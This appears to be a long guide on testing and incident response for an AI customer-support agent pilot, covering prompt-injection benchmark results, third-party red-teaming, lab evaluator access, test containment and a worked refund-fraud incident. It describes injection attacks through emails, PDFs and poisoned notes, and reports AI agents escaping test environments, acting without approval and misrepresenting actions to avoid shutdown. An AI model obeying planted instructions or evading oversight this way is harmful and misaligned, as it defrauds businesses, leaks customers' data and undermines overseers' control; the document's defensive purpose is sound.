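These are good results, but they go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. By September, the same model's rate was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added newer attacks and the tests had begun to include cases in which a safety classifier passes a request to an older model. An executive comparing two vendors' figures could easily mistake a difference like this for a difference between their products.

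The benchmark also makes its models look more resistant than they are. Anthropic reports scores only for models that participants did not target in the competitions, because targeted models do worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it means the 1.0% describes how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks written for other models. CAISI's experiments had shown that results can change a lot when attackers write for the specific model they are attacking.

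Anthropic's adaptive tests, in which an automated attacker from Gray Swan tried to hijack coding agents, gave much less comfortable results. In the table, the benchmark column shows the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and the other columns show the share of individual attempts that succeeded:

| Model | Benchmark of known attacks | Earlier adaptive attacker | Stronger adaptive attacker | Stronger attacker, with added safeguards |
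|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Opus 5 had the lowest rate of the three models against the earlier attacker and the highest against the stronger one, so a ranking of models applies only to the attacker used in the test. Anthropic presents the stronger attacker's results as a stress test. With 200 attempts per scenario and no added safeguards, that attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 38 of 40 scenarios and against the other two models in all 40.

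In that test, a safety classifier diverted about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through that older model. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted attacks, because the classifier decided which requests reached it.

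The added safeguards in the last column are detectors that examine what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They cut the attack success rate by more than half for each model in the table. Anthropic runs them in many of its own products, but a company that builds an agent directly on the model should ask whether it gets them too. If it doesn't, the column with the 56.9% rate reflects its situation better than the one with the 12.8% rate.

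Agents that work through a screen or a browser seem to have improved most. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that in a February 2026 test of screen control, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 17.8% of first attempts and in 78.6% of cases within 200 attempts. In Anthropic's September test of the same kind of work, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios after 200 attempts at each. The scenarios and the attacker may have changed between the tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

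For browsers, Anthropic reported in July that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which prompted The Decoder's headline. In September, again with all safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven of those scenarios and against Fable 5.1 in ten. Anthropic's testers had developed these attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, so even the result with safeguards on is little evidence of how the newer models would withstand an attacker who studies them, and it doesn't show that the problem is solved.

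### Why providers' scores don't line up

OpenAI's figures come from different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from the company's automated attacker, but more often when the attacks arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An agent that reads strangers' emails faces the second kind of attack, so the 0.05% a salesperson might quote is the wrong figure for judging its risk.

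OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra is much more resistant to jailbreaks, in which users try to misuse the model. This is only indirect evidence that it resists prompt injection, in which the hostile instruction is in someone else's text. A model can refuse to help a user commit a crime and still follow an instruction in an email to forward a file.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in mid-2026 and found that they differed on almost every point that a buyer would need to match, so buyers can't meaningfully compare the companies' percentages. Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests and its own browser evaluation, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation of connections to outside services. Google divided its safety information between two documents, and Meta, which releases models for others to run, had no equivalent document for a closed model.

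Each figure also applies to a particular model version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the September results. A retailer that starts a 40-day pilot on one version may finish it on another, so it should ask the provider for the scores of each version it will run.

### Carrying a score over to the support desk

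The benchmark's 0.0% result for tool-using agents does not show that the retailer's pilot is free of injection risk, for several reasons, the most important of which has little to do with statistics.

In most published scenarios, a user asks the agent to do one thing, and text from a stranger contains instructions to do another. The agent resists the attack by doing what the user asked. At the support desk, the stranger is the user, so a model could score perfectly on all of these benchmarks and still refund a customer who falsely claims to have returned a kettle.

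A general benchmark's tools also differ from the pilot's. The benchmark is unlikely to include delivery instructions from a checkout page or tracking text from a courier company, and no model score reflects whether the pilot's order lookup can return one customer's record or 90,000.

The effort attackers would put into a household-goods shop is hard to compare with that of the 464 people in the competition, but the rewards could be similar. The competition's entire prize fund was $40,000, and a thief who could reliably trigger refunds might take that much from the retailer in the last ten days of the staged pilot. Unlike the competitors, the thief would risk prosecution, and would also know less about the agent, but neither is much of a deterrent to someone using a false name and a free email account.

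Published scores are more useful for choosing a model. If two candidates were given the same test on the same date with comparable safeguards, and one fails 1% of the time and the other 30%, the retailer should prefer the first unless it does the job much worse. With fewer successful injections, fewer attempts reach the gateway and attackers have fewer chances to find a hole in it. But the better score doesn't justify raising the refund cap or giving the agent a wider view of the order database. Dziemian and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their results and call for defences in the design of the whole system, as well as better model training.

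The retailer can also compare its own test results with the published ones. Attackers who adapted to their target broke nearly every model in at least some scenarios, usually within a few hundred attempts. If the retailer's testers report that the model never followed a hostile instruction, the agent may be unusually robust, but more likely the testers replayed old attacks or stopped too soon. The executive should find out which before treating the result as good news.

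## Third-party testers: independence, access and reporting

The retailer's own engineers could run every test on the support desk, and they should run some of them. But because they drew the data-flow diagram and wrote the gateway's rules, they are likely to miss the same routes when they attack the agent that they missed when protecting it. They also have a reason to stop looking early if their manager has promised the pilot by spring. The six agencies advise regular third-party reviews of AI systems with high privileges.

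Outside testers have experience with attacks on other companies' agents, and they have less to lose from a bad result. They can't prove that the agent is safe or decide how much fraud the retailer can afford. They also know less about the business, and may not realize, for example, that the warehouse sometimes logs a returned parcel without opening it.

### The model, the product and the pilot

When a retailer asks for outside testing, the vendor may provide a genuine report that doesn't cover the agent the retailer will run. The report might cover only the model, or only the vendor's agent product, which adds filters, tool connections and default settings to the model. The pilot adds the retailer's own instructions, data, permissions and gateway to that product.

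| Object of the test | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How often does this version obey instructions hidden in an email? | The effect of the vendor's filters and the retailer's tools |
| Vendor's agent product | Can data leave through image links under the default settings? | The retailer's permissions, and any defaults it has changed |
| Configured pilot | Can a customer get a refund without a logged return? | Later versions, and attacks the testers didn't try |

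Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, warns that evaluators who test only a model may miss the effect of the software around it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports from her conference talk that this software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Solaiman also says that assessing a complete agent is still expensive, which helps explain why vendors more often have a report on the model than on the whole agent.

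Testers should also attack the pilot's ordinary software. In February 2026, an AI agent broke into McKinsey's internal AI platform, Lilli, in under two hours and extracted 46.5 million chat messages. The agent used SQL injection, according to *Securing AI agents* (2026), a white paper from the consulting firm Milliman. A test limited to hostile prompts could have missed that vulnerability. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends combining AI red-teaming with conventional security testing.

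### Access, scope and time

Milliman built a demonstration agent that books holidays in Cornwall, and the security company DeepKeep attacked it through its public endpoint without seeing any code. DeepKeep found nine problems, including one in which the agent disclosed the booking details of "a supposed third party". Testers who see only an agent's replies can't easily tell whether such details came from the database or whether the model made them up. If they came from the database, the disclosure would be a data breach, which an engineer would fix differently from an embarrassing model error.

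*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research finding that many rigorous audits need more than access to inputs and outputs. The retailer's contract should therefore give testers the agent's instructions, each tool's permissions, the gateway's rules and the complete logs, including requests the gateway refused.

The contract should define which systems the testers may attack but not restrict them to a list of approved texts, because they need to revise their attacks as they learn. They also need enough time. Suppose two testers have ten working days each, or 20 person-days. If they spend four person-days learning the system and checking the copy, three writing the report and three retesting fixes, they have ten left for attacks, which is less than a day and a half for each of the threat model's seven paths. The retailer would do better to spend most of that time on refunds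 and customers' addresses, and accept that some paths will get little attention.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a red team whose tools don't match the client's priorities can give the client a false sense of security. For example, a tester with an excellent set of chatbot attacks might never test the courier's tracking text, and the report should disclose that omission. OWASP advises testers to set minimum coverage in advance and to treat gaps in coverage as findings.

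Testers will probably ask for more access once they have started. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has agreed to assess some of OpenAI's safety evaluations under a rule that is useful here. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* commits Transluce to publishing what its staff requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected their conclusions. If the retailer's IT manager refuses to hand over the gateway's logs, the testers should say so in their report to the executive.

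The contract should also cover how the testers handle this material. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The retailer's copy contains only invented customers, but its logs and the list of successful attacks would still be valuable to a thief. The testers should use temporary credentials, store the results securely and delete them by an agreed date. If they use another company's AI model to write attacks, the retailer should know what data that company receives.

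### Who chooses and pays

No commercial tester is entirely independent of a paying client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which compares current assessments of AI companies with better future ones, says that evaluators now depend on those companies' goodwill. It proposes the goal of keeping evaluators' access and finances secure whatever they find.

A retailer can get close to this with ordinary contract terms. Its head of security or internal audit chooses the testers, so that the project manager can't pick a lenient firm. The retailer, not the vendor, pays the full fee, whether the report is good or bad. The original price includes the retest, because a project team that has to find more money for it may accept the fixes without testing them.

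A project team could still commission several tests and show the executive only the best one. Suppose any competent tester has a 70% chance of finding a serious flaw in the agent. A single test would miss it 30% of the time, but if the team hires three testers who work independently, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The team could then present a truthful report from a respectable firm that doesn't mention the flaw. The executive should ask for the results of every outside test of the pilot, including any that the team cancelled partway through.

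### Testers who also sell defences

After DeepKeep attacked the Cornwall agent, Milliman tested DeepKeep's own firewall on it. The firewall blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests. The white paper recommends dedicated firewalls and cites DeepKeep's as a robust example.

The conflict of interest doesn't invalidate DeepKeep's findings, which Milliman can reproduce on its own agent. The firewall's score deserves more suspicion because the paper doesn't report how many attacks the 94% is based on or whether the attackers adapted to the firewall. The firewall also checked only what users typed. In one of Milliman's own successful attacks, a hotel owner's database entry contained a fake notice that rival hotels had lost their licences, and the agent repeated it to a later customer who had asked an innocent question. Checking that customer's question would not have caught the notice.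 At the support desk, a 4% false alarm rate would also block 16 honest emails a day if customers' emails resembled Milliman's legitimate requests.

A company that sells defences may know more about attacks than one that only tests, so the retailer needn't exclude it. But the retailer should have someone else test any product the company recommends, and ask whether a cheaper change to the retailer's own software would close the same attack path.

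Ownership can create a less visible conflict of interest. In March 2026, OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes a widely used tool for attacking AI applications. Toolradar, a software review site, reports that the tool's core is still open source but that some teams now worry about its independence. The worry is modest because anyone can inspect open-source code, but a team testing an agent built on OpenAI's model could sensibly run a second tool. Testers should disclose their owners, the defences they sell, and any work for the vendor or provider in the past couple of years.

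### What the AI laboratories allow their assessors to report

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently brought outside assessors into their offices. These assessors examine the companies' models and safety practices, so their work can't replace a test of the support desk. But the published terms show why it matters who controls access and redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like" access for a METR team. It also says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's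 publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, and selected evaluations and records |
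| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in predefined categories, and decides what falls into each | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Apollo can't use what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

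OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

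Anthropic gives METR broader access, but outsiders still see little of the evidence. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A UK parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to provide the unredacted report, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

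*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that research on losing control of AI is too young for anyone to rely on an assessor's verdict without seeing the evidence. A test of the support desk has much clearer outcomes, since the gateway either paid a refund or didn't. But testers still choose which attacks to try and how to count them, and those choices can make a poor result look good.

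The retailer's executive is in a better position than the public or the committee, because the company has no trade secrets to keep from its own management. The closest parallel at OpenAI is the board-level Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's complete findings. The retailer's contract should require the testers to send their full report to the executive and the project team at the same time. The team can correct factual errors in a draft, but it should put any disagreement about severity in an attached reply and leave the testers' wording unchanged. If the vendor insists on redacting its confidential information, the testers should mark each redaction and explain how it affects their conclusions.

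Restrictions like Apollo's on using what employees say would be a mistake here. If a support employee tells the testers that staff approve every large refund without reading it, the executive needs to know, preferably without the employee's name.

### Flaws in someone else's product

The testers may find a fault in the vendor's software that the retailer can't fix. They may also have no right to look for one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* discusses how researchers who probe AI models risk losing their access or receiving legal threats. The retailer should get written permission from the vendor and the model's provider before the test begins. If a vendor refuses all testing, the executive has reason to keep the agent away from money and personal data.

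The contract should let the testers report a flaw to the vendor immediately and publish it after an agreed period. The vendor then has time to release a fix but can't hide a flaw that may affect hundreds of other customers. The retailer shouldn't wait for the fix. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, longer than the 40-day pilot, so the retailer needs the right to switch off the affected tool and tell its own executives why.

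### Recognising competent testers

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* is a buyer's guide to testing firms and automated tools. It is meant to help buyers tell serious testing from superficial offerings that only try to jailbreak a chatbot.

According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the guide's warning signs include stock attack libraries presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, severity scores that the tester can't explain or reproduce, and tests that examine a model's text but ignore its tool calls. Good signs include attacks that unfold over several messages, findings specific to the client's system, and manual checks of the most serious results.

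In *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), the German testing firm usd calls the guide solid but criticises its emphasis on automated tools. It also objects to the guide's division of AI systems into simple and advanced, because an apparently simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. usd sells tests by human experts, so it has an interest in criticising automated tools. But Nasr and colleagues' contest supports that criticism, because people broke scenarios that an automated search failed to break.

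Sellers can rehearse answers to any checklist, so the retailer can learn more by giving each candidate an hour with the data-flow diagram and asking how they would get a refund for a kettle that was never returned. A good candidate will ask who writes the "return received" entry, what happens when two requests arrive together, and whether the agent remembers the last email, while a weak one will talk about the size of a prompt library. The retailer should also ask for an anonymised report from an earlier test and the names of the people who would do the work, since the expert at the sales meeting may not be one of them.

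The best team may need both language-model specialists and cybersecurity testers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that critics of Anthropic and OpenAI ask why the companies rely on a few small research organisations instead of established cybersecurity firms. For the support desk, a language-model specialist might get the agent to request a false refund, while a payments tester would know how to get two requests past the daily cap.

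### When an internal team or a shared test is better

The case for outside testers is weaker at companies with a strong security team of their own. Internal testers know the business and can rerun the fixed attacks the same day the provider changes its model, while an outside firm may not be available for weeks. If the internal team reports to the head of risk and the project manager doesn't control its budget, it may even be more independent than a consultancy that hopes for repeat business.

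Mallah argues that self-assessment alone can't satisfy security requirements, and internal testers share an employer and many assumptions with the people who built the system. The internal team can reasonably do most of the testing, while outsiders review its plan, check a sample of its logs and test the most harmful attack paths themselves. Internal tests may be enough while the agent only drafts replies for staff to send, but the outsiders should finish before it can send emails or pay refunds.

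Customers of the same vendor also have good reason to share the cost of testing its product. If 50 companies each paid for ten days of testing, their testers would spend much of those 500 days finding the same flaws. A single 100-day assessment would cost a fifth as much and could go deeper, especially if the vendor let the testers see its source code, which it would be unlikely to do for 50 separate firms. The retailer could then spend its own testing budget on the order lookup, the gateway and the notes.

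The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the vendor will usually want to choose the testers and publish only a summary, so customers would do better to choose the testers jointly, perhaps through a trade association, and receive the full report. Second, if the shared testers miss a flaw, all 50 companies miss it, so a customer with more to lose than the others should still pay for some product testing of its own.

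### Containing the test

Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped their test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. In a support-desk pilot, the testers' automated attacker is a bigger worry than the agent being tested, because the attacker may itself be a capable agent told to keep trying until something works.

In October, CISA, the US National Security Agency and a Commerce Department centre responded with voluntary guidance for companies that develop advanced AI. It recommends technical barriers around test environments, monitoring from outside them, and deciding in advance when to shut down a test. The agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor the one being tested. They would allow AI systems to do red-teaming only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

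The retailer can apply the same ideas on a smaller scale. The testers' attacking agent should run in a sealed environment where the network blocks all connections except those to the copy of the support desk and to the model that runs the agent. The imitation courier service also protects the real courier company, which hasn't agreed to be attacked. A person should watch for blocked connections during the test and have the authority to stop it without asking the project manager.

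The US guidance calls for senior leaders to be involved in decisions to restart a paused test, and to know the risks beforehand. It also calls for testers to search the environment for anything an agent could use to persist there or to communicate without permission. For a copy as small as the retailer's, it is simpler to delete the whole environment once the testers have saved their logs, and to cancel every credential they used.

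## The incident playbook

The incident playbook should list who stops the agent, which records to save and whom to tell if something goes wrong in the live pilot. Staff need to know this beforehand because the pilot involves real customers and money, so they can't just delete it the way testers can delete their copy of the support desk.

Most companies already have a plan for cyber incidents such as a stolen password. The standard American reference is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3) by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, which NIST finalised in April 2025. It organises the work under the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, notes in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*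 (2025) that this edition describes outcomes, whereas earlier ones concentrated on procedure. The retailer can use SP 800-61r3 to check its plan for gaps, but it has to write the steps itself. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists updating the guide for AI as future work.

### Why an ordinary plan falls short

An ordinary incident plan relies on signs of an intruder, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. A hijacked agent uses its own valid credentials and permitted tools, so its logs look legitimate. Locking its account stops the agent but doesn't remove the cause, which may be a sentence in an unread email, or a saved note that takes effect again when the agent restarts.

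Technicians may also fail to reproduce the fault because, as the six agencies point out, an agent can respond to identical prompts with different actions. If an email misleads the agent one time in five, a technician who reruns it ten times has about an 11% chance of seeing nothing wrong and could close the case by mistake.

Robert Saul, who runs the team that helps AWS customers with incidents, thinks every phase of incident response needs rethinking for autonomous agents. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for its May workshop, he adds that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their plans.

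### Three causes that need different handling

If the agent marks a return as received when the warehouse has no parcel, an attacker may have planted the instruction in an email or a note. Investigators then need to find that text, look for copies elsewhere and work out what else the attacker tried.

The agent may also have marked the returns as received without any hostile text involved, perhaps because customers stop writing in when it does. A search for an injection would then find nothing, and the same fault could occur in any conversation. The retailer would have to narrow the agent's permissions, change its instructions or go back to an earlier version. It would also have to tell the provider.

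*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers this second cause. The US guidance, which followed the summer's escapes from test environments and is dated October 2026, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. In a footnote, the agencies say they don't treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, because they count the resulting action as instructed by an adversary.

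The guidance lists ten practices, covering technical controls, staff readiness, monitoring, evidence, shutdown, restart, and informing affected parties, governments and the public. The agencies say these may also apply to deployers. Much of the advice would help the retailer, but it doesn't cover the attack the retailer is most likely to face, so the guidance would not be enough as its whole playbook.

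The third cause is a person who acts on an agent's bad advice. In 2026 a Meta engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an AI agent analyse it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which relays a report by The Information, the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed it, exposing large amounts of data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled".

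The agent posted its advice without instruction or approval, but the data became visible only after an employee acted on it. Revoking the agent's credentials would probably not have ended the exposure. In a case like this, responders have to undo the employee's change, find out who else read the advice, and ask why one person could make such a change without a second check. At the support desk, the equivalent is an employee who approves a $650 refund because the agent's summary sounded convincing.

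Staff will rarely know the cause of an incident in the first ten minutes, so they should stop the harm first and determine the cause once they have the records.

### A support-desk incident from first email to restart

On the evening of day 31, a Monday, a contractor restores the agent's tool settings from an old backup, which undoes two of the retailer's controls. The agent can again mark a return as received, which the gateway accepts as proof, and the order lookup can again open any customer's order.

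| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:04 | An email arrives with a PDF "returns receipt" that contains instructions for the agent. The agent marks the goods as received, and the gateway pays $180. |
| 09:10–10:14 | Emails from three accounts obtain eight more refunds, worth $1,300. One email also asks for the delivery address on someone else's order, and the agent sends it at 09:51. |
| 10:20 | An hourly check compares refunds with the warehouse's own records, finds nine without a return and alerts the duty supervisor. |
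| 10:26 | The supervisor uses the stop switch. The gateway refuses all the agent's requests, the mail server holds its unsent replies, and new emails go to staff. |
| 10:31 | The IT manager revokes the agent's credentials and confirms that they no longer work. |
| 10:35–11:20 | IT staff copy the logs, emails, notes and settings. |
| 12:05 | The data protection officer compares the agent's replies with the order database and confirms that a stranger received a customer's address. |
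| 12:40 | She telephones that customer. |
| 15:10 | The IT manager traces the fault to the old backup. His staff find nine false entries in the notes and two more copies of the PDF in unread emails. |
| Wednesday 11:00 | The retailer reports the disclosure to the data protection authority. |
| Thursday | Engineers restore the correct settings and attack them again. |
| Friday 10:00 | The executive lets the agent restart, but only to draft replies. |

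The supervisor took six minutes to stop the agent after the alert, but the attack had already been running for 76 minutes. The retailer would gain more from checking refunds every ten minutes than from a faster supervisor. The retailer's daily cap raised no alarm because the nine false refunds and a few honest ones totaled fewer than 20. If nobody had noticed until the finance team's Friday check, the thieves could have taken up to $16,000.

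### Triggers and severity levels

A good trigger is an event that software or an employee can recognise without first deciding whether someone is attacking. CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection starts with a scan for known hostile phrasing and ends if the scan finds none. A PDF with new wording could pass that scan and continue to trigger refunds. The retailer's hourly check worked because it looked for refunds with no matching return and used warehouse records that the agent couldn't write to.

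Some of the best warnings will come from people outside the company, and the October guidance recommends a channel for affected third parties to report incidents. A customer who receives a stranger's address will probably write to the support inbox, where the agent would read the complaint and answer it. Complaints about the agent therefore need a route to a person, such as a telephone number at the foot of every reply.

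The US agencies advise organisations to score the severity of incidents but leave the details of a scoring system to future work. The retailer can write its own:

| Level | Triggers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gateway pays a refund with no warehouse return, a customer's data reaches someone else, or an outsider appears to be using the agent's credentials | Stop the whole agent at once and tell the executive within 30 minutes |
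| 2 | The gateway refuses five improper refunds in an hour, or staff find a false note that has caused no loss | Suspend the tool involved and investigate the same day |
| 3 | The gateway refuses a single improper request, or the agent sends a wrong but harmless reply | Keep the agent running, record the event and review it weekly |

Level 3 is worth the paperwork. A refused refund costs nothing, but a run of them may mean that someone is practising.

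### Who may stop the agent

In CoSAI's example of how to divide responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and legal and compliance staff give advice. This may suit a model that a whole bank relies on, but at the support desk, the trained supervisor on duty should be able to stop the agent themselves, without permission or fear of blame for a false alarm.

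Stopping the agent unnecessarily is likely to do less harm than stopping it too late. The inbox receives about 50 emails an hour over an eight-hour day, so a mistaken half-hour stop leaves staff with about 25 emails to answer, while a delayed stop could let the agent send another address to a stalker. Saul (2026) advises teams to decide before an incident how to weigh these risks, using a decision tree that shows what they can isolate without breaking the business and the consequences of doing nothing. In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) reports that CISA has also called for faster containment and for authorising it in advance. CISA is concerned with attackers who use AI agents, but slow approval also prolongs the harm when the agent is the organisation's own.

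Software can act sooner than a supervisor. The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the hourly check had automatically disabled the refund tool at 10:20, the retailer would have saved those six minutes. Someone might learn to trigger the rule on purpose, but staff can process refunds by hand for a morning.

The playbook should name the people in charge of the investigation, the technical work, refunds, personal data and public statements, and list a deputy and a telephone number for each. The person who can restart the agent should be more senior than the person who can stop it.

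### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

The stop switch has to work independently of the model. Typing "stop" into the agent relies on a model that someone may have manipulated, and the agencies warn that agents can misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. The retailer's switch therefore acts on the gateway and the mail server.

Responders have to revoke the agent's ten-minute credentials separately, because they would otherwise remain usable for a few minutes after the stop, and any that a thief had copied might work from another computer. Saul recommends making a list, before any incident, of every role, key and service account that an AI system uses, since responders can't revoke a key they have forgotten. The head of payments should also look for refunds that the bank hasn't completed, because it may still be possible to cancel them.

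CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containing an incident. This protects evidence that some of the containment measures it lists, such as resetting an agent's memory, would destroy. But the retailer would keep paying thieves for the 45 minutes its IT staff needed to copy files. It can avoid both problems by blocking the agent's actions first, then copying everything, and only then cleaning up.

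Because a model may never produce the same output again, the records have to show what happened without a rerun. For each affected conversation, the team should save:

- the original email and attachments, and the text that the software extracted from them
- the agent's instructions, settings and permissions at the time
- everything else the model read, including order fields, tracking data and notes
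- the model's raw output, each tool call, and the reply from the tool or gateway
- the notes as they stood before and after the conversation
- the name and version of the model that answered, with times and a session number that links the records
- what staff saw on their screens and approved

Goli (2026) observes in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* that security teams can usually state what an agent is allowed to do, and asks whether they can prove what it did. In this incident, the permissions on file would have misled the investigators because the backup had changed them overnight.

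The six agencies warn that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive. That is a problem for a company with thousands of agents, but a small one for this pilot. Even at a megabyte per email, the whole pilot would produce 16 gigabytes of logs, which fits on a memory stick. Privacy is the harder problem, since the logs contain customers' emails and addresses. The retailer should restrict who can read the logs and set a date for deleting them.

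SANS, a security training organisation, asks in a readiness quiz whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its evidence, or could only report finding no sign of tampering. One way to provide that proof is to compute a digital fingerprint of each log file as soon as it is complete and store the fingerprints somewhere else. Any later change to a file changes its fingerprint.

Investigators may want to use an AI tool to read the logs. CoSAI cautions that attackers can target such tools too, and these logs contain the hostile PDF, so the tool should run in an isolated environment without the ability to take actions. SANS notes that the company's model provider might also refuse to process the evidence, which the team should check during a drill.

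### Removing the hostile text and undoing the damage

Staff start the search with the conversations that ended in harm. Anything the agent read in those conversations is suspect, even if it arrived weeks earlier. Staff then look for the same text, or reworded versions of it, everywhere the agent reads: the inbox, attachments, the checkout's delivery-instructions field and the notes. They treat unread emails as urgent because a restarted agent would open those first. The instructions that Varonis planted in Copilot Personal's memory survived a password change, so staff still need to do this search after changing credentials.

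In CoSAI's sample playbook for poisoned memory, the team cuts off access to the affected entries, takes a snapshot, compares the entries with earlier harmless ones, and then deletes or relabels them. If the retailer can't tell which notes are false, it can restore all of them to their state before 09:04 on Tuesday and re-enter the genuine ones by hand, which would take perhaps an hour for a single morning's notes.

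The damage may also have spread to other systems. Someone should reread every summary the agent wrote that morning for the staff who approve large refunds. The retailer should compare the agent's account of its actions with the payment records and mail log, which the agent can't alter. The IT manager should also replace any password or key the agent could see.

The head of payments can then try to recover the $1,480, and the support manager can correct any false replies. The retailer can't undo the disclosure of the customer's address, so it can only warn her quickly and plainly, and offer help if she fears the person who asked for the address.

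### Whom to notify, and by when

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds the retailer if it is based in the EU or sells to people there. Under Article 33, a company must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the company to tell the people affected without undue delay. The UK has kept the 72-hour rule.

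The 72 hours include nights and weekends. European regulators treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. Here that was 12:05 on Tuesday, when the data protection officer confirmed the disclosure, so her deadline is 12:05 on Friday. A cautious officer would count from the 10:20 alert, in case the authority later argues that the retailer should have looked sooner.

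She can report the breach before the investigation is finished, because the GDPR lets companies supply missing details later. The report has to describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. Somebody asked for one particular person's address, so she is right to treat the risk as high and to telephone before she writes to the authority. A company must keep a record even of breaches it decides aren't serious enough to report.

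Refund fraud alone is not a personal data breach, but false notes can be, because the GDPR's definition covers unauthorised alteration of personal data as well as disclosure.

The duties vary elsewhere. All 50 US states have their own breach notification laws, as CoSAI notes, and many apply only when a name leaks together with data such as a social security or bank account number, so a home address might not qualify. Banks, health organisations and operators of critical infrastructure face further rules. The retailer's insurer and payment company may also require prompt notice under their contracts. Before the pilot begins, a lawyer should turn these requirements into one page of names, deadlines and draft letters, so that staff don't have to research the law during an incident.

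### The provider's part in the investigation

Some of the evidence is on the provider's servers. The provider may be the only one who knows whether a safety classifier sent a request to a different model, whether the model changed that week, or whether other customers have reported the same attack. It may also hold the only trace of a leak, as with the Deep Research flaw.

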